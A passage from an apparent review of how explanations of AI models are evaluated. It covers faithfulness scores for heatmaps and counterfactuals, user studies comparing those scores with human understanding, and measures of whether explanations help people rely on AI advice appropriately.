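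These tests measure how well an explanation agrees with a person, which indicates faithfulness only if the model uses the same evidence the person would. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road loses points because the road lies outside the box around the car. Similarly, if radiologists had outlined the lungs in the COVID-19 X-rays, the heatmaps that exposed the models' use of X-ray markers would have scored worst.

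Overlap and removal scores can favour different methods for the same model. On a dataset of articles about clinical trials, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlighted words with the evidence that people had marked. Attention weights scored 0.506 out of 1 for agreement, against 0.014 for random highlighting. But on comprehensiveness, a removal score, they did no better than random highlighting (−0.002 against −0.001). Gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each word's representation changed slightly, scored only 0.016 for agreement but had the best comprehensiveness, at 0.046. The model was not very accurate on this dataset and all the comprehensiveness values were small, so this example shows that the scores can conflict, but not how often. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that even passages marked by people, which researchers use as the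 gold standard, do not always score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Scores for counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are easier to check than heatmaps. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt, a program can lower the debt by €3,000 and run the model again. The explanation is valid if the model now approves the loan. Since this check shows whether the explanation is true of the model, the other scores mostly measure how useful or realistic the suggested change is.

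Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, set out seven of these. With *x* as the original input and *x*′ as the changed one, the two simplest are

sparsity = the number of factors *i* for which *x*ᵢ ≠ *x*′ᵢ

proximity = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ|, summed over all factors.

Lower is better for both proximity and sparsity. Before calculating proximity, the program puts all factors on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its range, which is €60,000 for debt, 40 years for time in a job and 60 years for age. Then €3,000 less debt has a proximity of 3,000/60,000 = 0.05, another year in the job has 1/40 = 0.025, and being ten years older has 10/60 = 0.17. All three change a single factor, so they tie on sparsity, even though the applicant cannot make herself older. Another year in the job scores better on proximity than repaying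 €3,000, regardless of which would be easier for her.

Other scores measure whether the changed case is realistic. Closeness is the average distance between the changed case and the most similar cases in the training data. Liedeker and colleagues used the five most similar. A counterfactual in which a 20-year-old has held a job for 15 years would score badly. The oracle score multiplies the probabilities that the original model and a second, separately trained model give for the new outcome. If the bank's model gives approval a probability of 0.95 and the second model gives it 0.40, the score is 0.38, so the change may exploit a quirk of the bank's model.

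Completeness adds up the importance of the model's top factors and measures the share that belongs to the factors the counterfactual changes. The importance values come from SHAP, a feature attribution method, so any error in SHAP carries over into the score.

A high average can also hide the cases in which a method found no explanation. The method Liedeker and colleagues used produced valid counterfactuals for fewer than half of the cases in each dataset: 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset and 25 of 60 heart patients. Among the explanations they showed to people, the scores were only weakly related to users' ratings.

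### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Some heatmap methods fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the heatmap after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that reflected this learning should have changed completely.

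Heatmaps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, produced almost the same heatmap for the trained and the random network. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, a viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pixels that counted for and against the answer no longer matched those in the original heatmap.

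Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using any model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps. Outlines tend to follow the object that a viewer expects the model to use, so these pictures can look convincing even though they contain no information about the model.

In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Although such a network has learned nothing that helps with new images, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

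*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result of this sanity check depends on the task. It tested a network trained to label only one of several objects in a picture. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. The paper still accepts that a method is useless for debugging if its output does not depend on the model.

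Guided backpropagation's mixed record with the hospital tags on children's X-rays fits both results. An engineer can reject a method that fails the check on her kind of task, but passing is much weaker evidence in its favor, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass too.

### Scores that disagree with each other

Li and colleagues applied five scores to the same heatmaps. One was the average fall. Another was the gap between the model's probabilities when the program removes the least important pixels first and when it removes the most important first. A third score compares a heatmap with the average heatmap for several models, on the theory that good models use similar evidence. This score would penalise a faithful heatmap of a model that relies on an unusual shortcut.

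Their fourth score is infidelity, which treats a feature attribution as a prediction. If *I* is a random change to the input and *φ* the list of attributions, then

infidelity = the average of [Σ *φ*ᵢ*I*ᵢ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))]².

For example, if the attributions imply that a change will lower a loan score by 10 points and the score falls by 6, the squared error is 16. For the fifth score, the researchers added artificial patches to some training images and changed those images' labels, so that the model had to use the patch. They then checked whether the heatmap highlighted the patch.

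The table gives the results for one image classifier. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

| Heatmap | Average fall (higher is better) | Gap between removal orders (higher is better) | Match with other models (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Match with planted patch (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
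| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |

Each of the three methods comes first on at least one score. The average fall is nearly the same for Grad-CAM as for random pixels, presumably because removing almost any pixels soon ruins a picture. The gap between removal orders corrects for this. The planted patch test distinguishes random heatmaps from the three methods but cannot rank the methods, since they all find the patch almost perfectly.

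Across all the image and text models tested, the highest correlation between any two scores was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and infidelity is reversed so that higher is better. Several pairs had correlations close to zero. Scores for written explanations also conflict. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness scores led to opposite verdicts on 48% of the items in one dataset, averaged over four language models.

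Some methods also have an advantage because they work much like the test. LIME, which repeatedly hides parts of the input to see what changes, did consistently well on text. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to its similarity to removal tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that measures the effect of setting each feature to zero should in theory rank first when the score is the change in probability.

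### Repairs, and a new problem

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) traces the history of several methods for handling the strange inputs that removal creates. ROAR retrains the model on images with the important pixels missing, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. But the score then applies to the retrained model, which may use different evidence from the original. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the holes with estimated pixels. It also addresses the problem that a hole's shape can reveal what was removed, as a bird-shaped gap would. The 2026 paper regenerates the input without the removed content and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of items at random.

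Picard and colleagues looked for a better replacement for deleted pixels. Existing replacements either left information behind or produced unnatural images, and classifiers often made confident predictions from pictures that contained nothing but the replacement. Filling the holes with an image generator fails for the husky classifier that relied on snow, because the generator would replace the deleted snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that produces no signal in the model's second-to-last layer. This removed more information while staying closer to the training data, but it is still a compromise, and each model needs its own image.

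*XAI-Units* (2025) provides small neural networks built by hand, so researchers know the correct attributions without a person's label. This is a stricter test than planting a patch, because a trained model's high accuracy does not guarantee that it used the planted feature, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* A method that passes on a simple handmade network may still fail on a large trained one, and *XAI-Units* does not claim to give a definitive ranking of methods.

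Other researchers now optimise explanations for the scores directly. *DeepFaith* (2025) combines ten faithfulness scores into one training objective, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion curves. These scores are imperfect measures of faithfulness. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither insertion nor deletion constrains the computation inside the model. A selection of pixels could produce the original answer by a different internal route than the whole picture does. Once developers have trained a method on a score, a high value on that score is no longer independent evidence that the method works.

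### What a good score supports

A high deletion score is evidence that replacing the highlighted pixels in this way makes this model's probability fall quickly on images like these. It does not establish that another replacement would have the same effect or that the method will work on another model. Li and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did well on two sizes of one network design but not on a third. An engineer should therefore score methods on her own model and use more than one replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does.

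Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that some disagreement is unavoidable because an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, which a heatmap does not. Highlighting "superb" in a film review could mean that the model needed the word or that the word alone would have been enough. If the review also says "wonderful", "superb" may be enough without being needed, so the highlight will score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They advise choosing a score based on what people will use the explanation to assert.

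Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons given must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lenders may find those reasons by comparing an applicant either with all applicants or only with those who barely passed. Suppose an applicant has been in her job for eight months, while the average is five years among all applicants and nine months among those who barely passed. Her short time in the job could be a main reason for refusal in the first comparison and hardly count in the second.

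Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved profile and names the factors that account for most of the difference. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure always selects the notice that does best on one faithfulness score. An auditor who saw a perfect score could therefore conclude only that the software had followed the procedure, and would still have to ask whether the approved profile was a fair comparison and whether the law calls for this kind of reason.

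No computed score measures what the applicant or the loan officer learns from an explanation. A higher score may make no difference to them. Baer and colleagues found no conclusive difference in how well people predicted a simulated AI's decisions when its explanations were 85% rather than 100% correct.

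## Experiments that compare computed scores with what people understand

To learn whether a computed score predicts how well an explanation serves people, researchers have to score explanations and test the same ones with people who use them. Few researchers have done this. Most who did compared existing explanation methods and found that explanations with better scores did not reliably help people more.

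### Checking a classifier's answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. For each photograph, they saw the classifier's label and its confidence in that label. About half the people checked photographs from ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 categories of mostly everyday things, and the others checked photographs of 120 dog breeds. The classifier had labelled a third of the pictures correctly. It had mislabelled the other two-thirds, half of which were adversarial images that the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make it fail.

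One group saw only the label and the confidence. Three other groups also saw an explanation:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that makes the classifier most confident in its label
- the three training photographs from the predicted category that most resembled the picture in the classifier's internal representation.

A fifth group saw a heatmap from a program that highlights the most prominent object in any picture without using the classifier. This was a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

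| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, heatmaps made little difference, but people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the placebo. On dog breeds, no explanation helped, and people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs than with no explanation. Few lay people can tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, so a photograph of the wrong breed can seem to confirm the AI's answer.

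These two explanations also made people more willing to accept the classifier's label. On unaltered dog photographs, half of them wrongly labelled, people accepted 67% of the labels when shown no explanation and 73% when shown either of the two. They caught 42% of the wrong labels without an explanation, but only about a third with either explanation.

An explanation that leads people to accept more labels can look harmful in a test where most labels are wrong and helpful in one where most are right. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the classifier's accuracy on the full collections. After reweighting, the group shown similar photographs scored highest on dog breeds, at 82.9%. An automatic rule that accepts every label with at least 50% confidence would score 81.1%, more than the groups shown heatmaps or confidence alone. On everyday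 photographs, people shown a heatmap scored up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people without one and 80.8% for a similar rule.

People did about as well with the placebo heatmap as with Grad-CAM on both collections, so Grad-CAM's information about the classifier cannot have helped them much. This is partly because anyone who recognises a lorikeet can check the label "lorikeet" by looking at the photograph, without understanding the classifier. Grad-CAM may have helped when people lacked such knowledge. In everyday categories they said they did not know, they were right 72% of the time with Grad-CAM and 67% with the placebo, though each figure is based on only about 200 answers.

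Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether overlap scores predicted people's accuracy. For the correctly labelled photographs, they scored the heatmaps with the pointing game, intersection over union, and a stricter version that counts a heatmap as correct only if its overlap with the box around the object exceeds one half. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations with accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on photographs of dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often decided correctly even when the heatmap missed the object.

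However, the design makes weak correlations likely. Only about two people saw each combination of picture and heatmap, so a picture's measured accuracy was often 0%, 50% or 100%, and this noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The calculation also left out the pictures the classifier got wrong, where an explanation would have been most useful. And since overlap scores measure agreement with a box a person drew, the result is weak evidence about whether more faithful heatmaps would have helped.

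Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision repeated the task on everyday photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM made 68.0% correct decisions, and the six who used similar photographs made 76.7%. None worked without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered them. The gap is uncertain with so few people, but it is in the same direction as the gap among lay participants. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of heatmaps, also found that other types of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps.

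### Predicting the model's answer

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's answer instead of the right one, is a better test of whether they understand the model.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, in each of three rounds. Some saw a heatmap with every picture they studied. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a placebo group saw maps of what stands out to the eye, which a program made without using the classifier.

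Participants saw no heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap can give the answer away. If a method drew red maps for wolves and blue maps for huskies, people could predict the classifier's every answer from the colour without learning how it worked. The researchers also withheld the true labels. In two of their three scenarios, they chose the pictures so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, so a participant who named each animal correctly would do no better than guessing.

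They recruited 1,150 people online and kept the answers of 723 after screening, about 30 for each condition in each scenario. To compare methods, they defined a measure called Utility:

Utility after session *k* = share of answers predicted correctly by people who studied explanations / share predicted correctly by people who studied none.

The first scenario used a classifier that was trained to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had built to test LIME. People who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of its answers in the three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for the baseline group. Dividing the Grad-CAM group's accuracy by the baseline group's gives 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, where a value above 1 means that explanations helped. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of these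 values, and the published figures match the plain average of the three sessions, which is 1.34 for Grad-CAM.

In the second scenario, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which an otherwise accurate classifier often confused. The table gives the overall Utility of each method. Occlusion covers parts of the picture one at a time and records how the output changes. "Gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient.

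| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Utility is better suited to comparing methods within one column than to comparing columns, because its maximum depends on the baseline. The baseline group for leaves predicted 70% to 79% of the answers correctly, so even perfect predictions in all three tests would have given a Utility of only 1.33. For huskies and wolves, the maximum was 1.63.

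Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves. This strengthens the earlier finding about LIME, since Ribeiro and colleagues had no comparison group and asked students whether they trusted the classifier. For leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly helped, although plain gradients had tied for last among the real methods in the husky scenario. For foxes, no method beat the baseline.

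The placebo fared much worse here than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where people checked labels as well with it as with Grad-CAM. For huskies and wolves, people given the placebo did slightly worse than the baseline, while those given Grad-CAM did far better. This difference would make sense if forward simulation measures knowledge of the model and label checking mostly measures knowledge of the pictures. There is only thin evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion, repeated in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The placebo's deficits were small, and for leaves it came out slightly above the baseline.

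Colin and colleagues next investigated why heatmaps sometimes fail. They first compared Utility with faithfulness, which they measured as 1 minus the deletion score. Low faithfulness did not explain why heatmaps failed on foxes. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure, so the relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative.

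This is evidence against using the deletion score to choose a method for people, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. Each scenario had only six methods to compare, and the ranking by deletion score can change with the colour or pattern that replaces the deleted pixels. A method might also have scored well but produced heatmaps that were hard to read. Colin and colleagues checked this by measuring how far a standard image-compression program could shrink each heatmap, because simpler pictures should compress better. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain the failure on foxes either.

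Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. A highlighted patch of snow reveals that the classifier relies on snow, but a highlighted ear does not reveal whether it distinguishes two foxes by the ear's length, width or colour. In support of this, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. That correlation was strong, but it draws on only three scenarios, which also differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, a more faithful heatmap would not have helped anyone with the foxes, because heatmaps cannot show the missing information.

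### Partial agreement between people and programs

The relation between computed scores and what people understand can also depend on the type of picture. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people and a neural network pictures with 95% of each hidden, leaving visible only the parts that a heatmap method ranked as most important for that network. People judged whether the visible part matched a word such as "office" or "lighthouse", and the network tried to classify it. The network's result is in effect a computed score similar to sufficiency, since it measures whether the highlighted part alone supports the answer.

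The researchers compared Grad-CAM with XRAI, a method that highlights whole regions of a picture. In the stricter of two experiments, with 24 people, the error rate for pictures of lighthouses and windmills was 15.0% with Grad-CAM and 7.5% with XRAI. XRAI did worse on offices and dining rooms, with an error rate of 16.2% compared with 6.0% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse instead of its top, while XRAI tended to pick out a table leg or a dark computer screen that was hard to recognize.

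For pictures of lighthouses and windmills, the network did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM, as people did. The right class was among its five best guesses for 50% of these pictures with XRAI and 30% with Grad-CAM. For landscapes, both the network and people did better with Grad-CAM, although the difference for people was significant in only one of the two experiments. The network could not recognise any office or dining room from 5% of the picture. When it received larger portions, it did best with XRAI, the method people had done worst with at 5%.

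The results for people and the network differed most on regions that other people had chosen, either through recorded eye movements or by drawing outlines by hand. People made errors about 8% of the time with either type. For lighthouses and windmills, the network's five best guesses included the right class in 80% of the pictures with drawn regions, but in only 35% of those with regions from eye movements, perhaps because these regions consisted of scattered blobs. The experiments used only 20 pictures of each type and one network, and they tested whether people could recognise a scene, not whether they understood the network. They show that results from a program and from people can rank methods the same way for one type of picture, but may not do so for another.

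Kares and colleagues, whose work Baer and colleagues review, compared three heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs using computed scores, tasks that tested people's understanding, and people's own ratings. The best method depended on the measure used.

### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Computed scores for counterfactual explanations do not predict people's opinions much better. Liedeker and colleagues selected 85 counterfactuals from three datasets: 30 about whether a mushroom is poisonous, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 of them, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants answered five questions on a four-point scale, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying, and the researchers averaged the answers into one quality rating.

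Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven scores was significantly related to this rating. Its correlation with the rating was 0.307, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1. The significant score is called the trust score, but it does not measure people's trust. It divides the changed case's distance to the nearest training cases of any other class by its distance to the nearest training cases of the new class, so a high value means that the changed case clearly belongs to the class the model now assigns it.

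The results for individual datasets suggest that the near-zero averages hid opposite effects. In the mushroom dataset, ratings fell as counterfactuals changed more factors or changed them by larger amounts, with significant correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive. Higher diversity scores, which mean that the changed factors are more independent of each other, were associated with lower ratings for mushrooms and higher ratings for obesity. For heart disease, no score was significantly related to any rating.

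Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. Their inference assumes that a higher number meant a better rating, but the questionnaire ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing the scale. The signs differ between the datasets either way, so a developer could not apply a rule such as "fewer changes are better" to both.

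Combining the scores did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on explanations that were not used to train it. On average, every kind of model that ran reliably was worse at predicting the ratings than guessing the mean rating each time. The best result they describe in detail came from a model that used three scores and explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction for heart disease. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

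With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more. It could easily have missed weaker ones, so a non-significant result here does not rule out a relation. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a score with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use as a substitute for people's ratings. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to replace a user study, but correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 remain possible and could still be useful.

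The study also does not show how faithfulness affects people, because all 85 counterfactuals were valid. The explanations were all true of the model, and the seven scores measured differences in how small, realistic or relevant their changes were. Participants rated how good an explanation seemed and did not have to use what they read, so their ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility than of understanding.

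### Changing only the faithfulness

Baer and colleagues give several reasons why comparisons of existing methods could miss a real effect of faithfulness. Heatmap methods differ in many ways, including how much of the picture they highlight and how complicated the result looks, and any of these differences could help or hinder people. The methods' faithfulness scores are also often close together. Finally, people can often solve tasks with photographs by using what they already know, even when the explanation is poor.

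A researcher can avoid the first problem by deliberately making explanations wrong. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which such explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially people without expertise. Experiments on architectural styles and logic puzzles gave similar results. But all of these experiments compared correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones, whereas computed scores measure degrees of correctness. The experiments also measured how well people did the task with the AI's help, so people may have changed how much they relied on the AI without any change in how well they understood it.

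Baer and colleagues therefore varied faithfulness in steps and used a task that nobody could solve from general knowledge. Each of their 200 participants saw wavy lines made of 200 points. A program had drawn each line at random and then added either a peak or a valley that covered 30 points. A simulated AI put lines with the added peak in class A and lines with the added valley in class B. The random part of each line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily spot the added one without help.

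A heatmap marked the region that had determined the answer. For one group it covered exactly the right 30 points. For the other three groups the researchers shifted it sideways, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still lay over the right region. At 70%, for example, the heatmap was 9 points out of place. Its colours, smoothness and general appearance stayed the same. Because the researchers had written the rule, they knew how faithful each heatmap was without estimating it with a score.

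Participants first predicted the class of 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Unlike Colin and colleagues, the researchers left the heatmaps on screen during the test. The heatmaps didn't reveal the class, because they showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley. Random guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

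| Heatmap over the right region | People | Average share predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People predicted 14.6 percentage points fewer answers correctly with 70% faithful heatmaps than with fully faithful ones, and 16.5 points fewer with 55% faithful heatmaps. Both differences were significant, as was the drop from 85% to 70%. Accuracy barely fell between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a drop of 10 points or more, equivalent to two extra errors in 20 predictions. At 70%, most people were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

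The average was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may be no effect or one large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues think that understanding may collapse below some threshold between 70% and 100%, but four levels are too few to locate it or to rule out a steady decline over that range.

Participants' results were also more divided than the averages suggest. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% faithful, nobody got more than 75% right. Less faithful heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. It is unclear why so many people failed with fully faithful heatmaps. When the researchers asked what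 pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured areas and not the line underneath, so they may not have understood what the heatmap was for.

Forward simulation also has limits, because people can predict an AI's outputs without being able to state its rule. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully faithful heatmaps named peaks and valleys as the pattern. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named it, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known what to look for but been unable to express it. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule. An engineer who has to repair a model needs to be able to state the rule, so predicting well would not be enough.

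People were poor judges of their own understanding when the heatmaps were unfaithful. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Ratings of the explanations correlated with performance at 0.28 to 0.43 when heatmaps were fully faithful, but the correlations were mostly close to zero at the other levels. Even in the 100% group, the relation held mainly among people who predicted well. Ratings were almost unrelated to performance among the 28 who scored below 80%, so a developer could not have used them to find the people the explanation had not helped.

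### How large a difference has to be

The experiment by Baer and colleagues helps explain why comparisons of existing methods find so little. Suppose a study has 30 people in each group, as Colin and colleagues had for each method, and people vary as much as in the 100% and 85% groups. If the true difference between two methods were 6.6 points, the study's estimate of it would have a standard error of about 5.4 points, and the study would detect the difference only about one time in four. Differences in readability between the methods could easily hide or reverse it. A weak correlation between scores and performance is therefore compatible with a real effect of faithfulness.

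The experiment does not support computed scores either, because Baer and colleagues set faithfulness directly, whereas a deletion or infidelity score only estimates it, and these estimates often conflict. The simulated AI was also simpler than any real one, and it was always right. If a real model relied on a shortcut, a faithful heatmap would highlight something that looks irrelevant, and people might dismiss it. Every participant had a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the shifted ones misled people or merely failed to inform them.

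The experiments support avoiding explanations that badly misplace what drove the model's output, because people who rely on them learn little or nothing about the model. These results give much less reason to prefer one method to another over a small difference in score. For example, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad differed by only 0.008 in the average fall that Li and colleagues measured, and no experiment suggests that a person would notice such a gap. Nobody knows how large a gap must be for people to notice it, because nobody has established where the heatmaps of real models lie on the scale from 55% to 100%.

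## Controlled experiments on whether explanations lead people to rely on AI correctly

Someone can understand how a model works and still not know when to follow it. The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment was always right, so nobody could over-rely on it. Other researchers have given people AI advice that was sometimes wrong, let them make the final decision, and compared those who saw an explanation with those who saw only the advice.

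### Counting good and bad reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of decisions in which a person ends up agreeing with the AI, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. It is hard to interpret, because the person might have given the same answer without any advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict, and calculate two shares:

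switching to right advice = cases in which the person switched to the right answer / all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

resisting wrong advice = cases in which the person kept the right answer / all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A person who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 100% on both.

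Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of a model that gets 70 of them right. Before she sees its recommendations, she gets 40 of those 70 right and 24 of the other 30, for a total of 64. Switching to the model's answer would therefore correct her in 30 cases and make her wrong in 24. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
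| Switches to right advice | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 20 of 24 (83%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Agrees with the model | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Decides correctly | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

If explanations lead a person to accept 20 more recommendations, ten right and ten wrong, a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations did nothing, and one who measured only agreement might call them a success. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model is right 70% of the time, a final accuracy of 70% is compatible with any level of agreement from 40% to 100%.

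Accuracy can also rise although nobody's judgement has improved. If a person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and follows a random share *A* of them, and the model is right with probability *p*, then

expected accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

If the AI is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7), someone who follows 60% of its recommendations will be right 54% of the time on average, and someone who follows 80% will be right 62% of the time. An explanation could produce that gain just by persuading people to follow the AI more often. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe a group of experiments that fits this pattern. The AI was much more accurate than the people, and explanations made the people more accurate, but still no more accurate than the AI alone.

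Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. To improve on the model, the person must overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones. The loan officer overrules 20 of each without explanations and ten of each with them, so she only matches the model. In small experiments, people can also beat the model by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows seven out of ten recommendations at random from a 70% accurate model has an 18% chance of beating it.

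Real participants often do worse than this officer. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw a model's predictions and explanations while judging whether defendants would reoffend. The model was right about 67% of the time. People followed 86% of its predictions and were right 61.5% of the time, less often than if they had always followed it, because they overruled right predictions in 10.0% of all cases and wrong ones in only 4.1%.

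*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of such losses: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and failing to tell which recommendations to follow. A designer might correct the officer's overall rate of agreement by telling her how accurate the model is, but the officer would need information about each application to know which recommendations to reject.

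Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes at all. Two loan applicants may have identical files and get the same recommendation from a model, and then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the model both times was right in one case and wrong in the other, although she couldn't have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the model. Their objection is strongest where outcomes depend heavily on chance. Where a model's errors follow a pattern that people could notice, researchers can still tell whether they noticed it by counting how often they were right to follow the model over many cases.

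### Agreement with right and wrong advice

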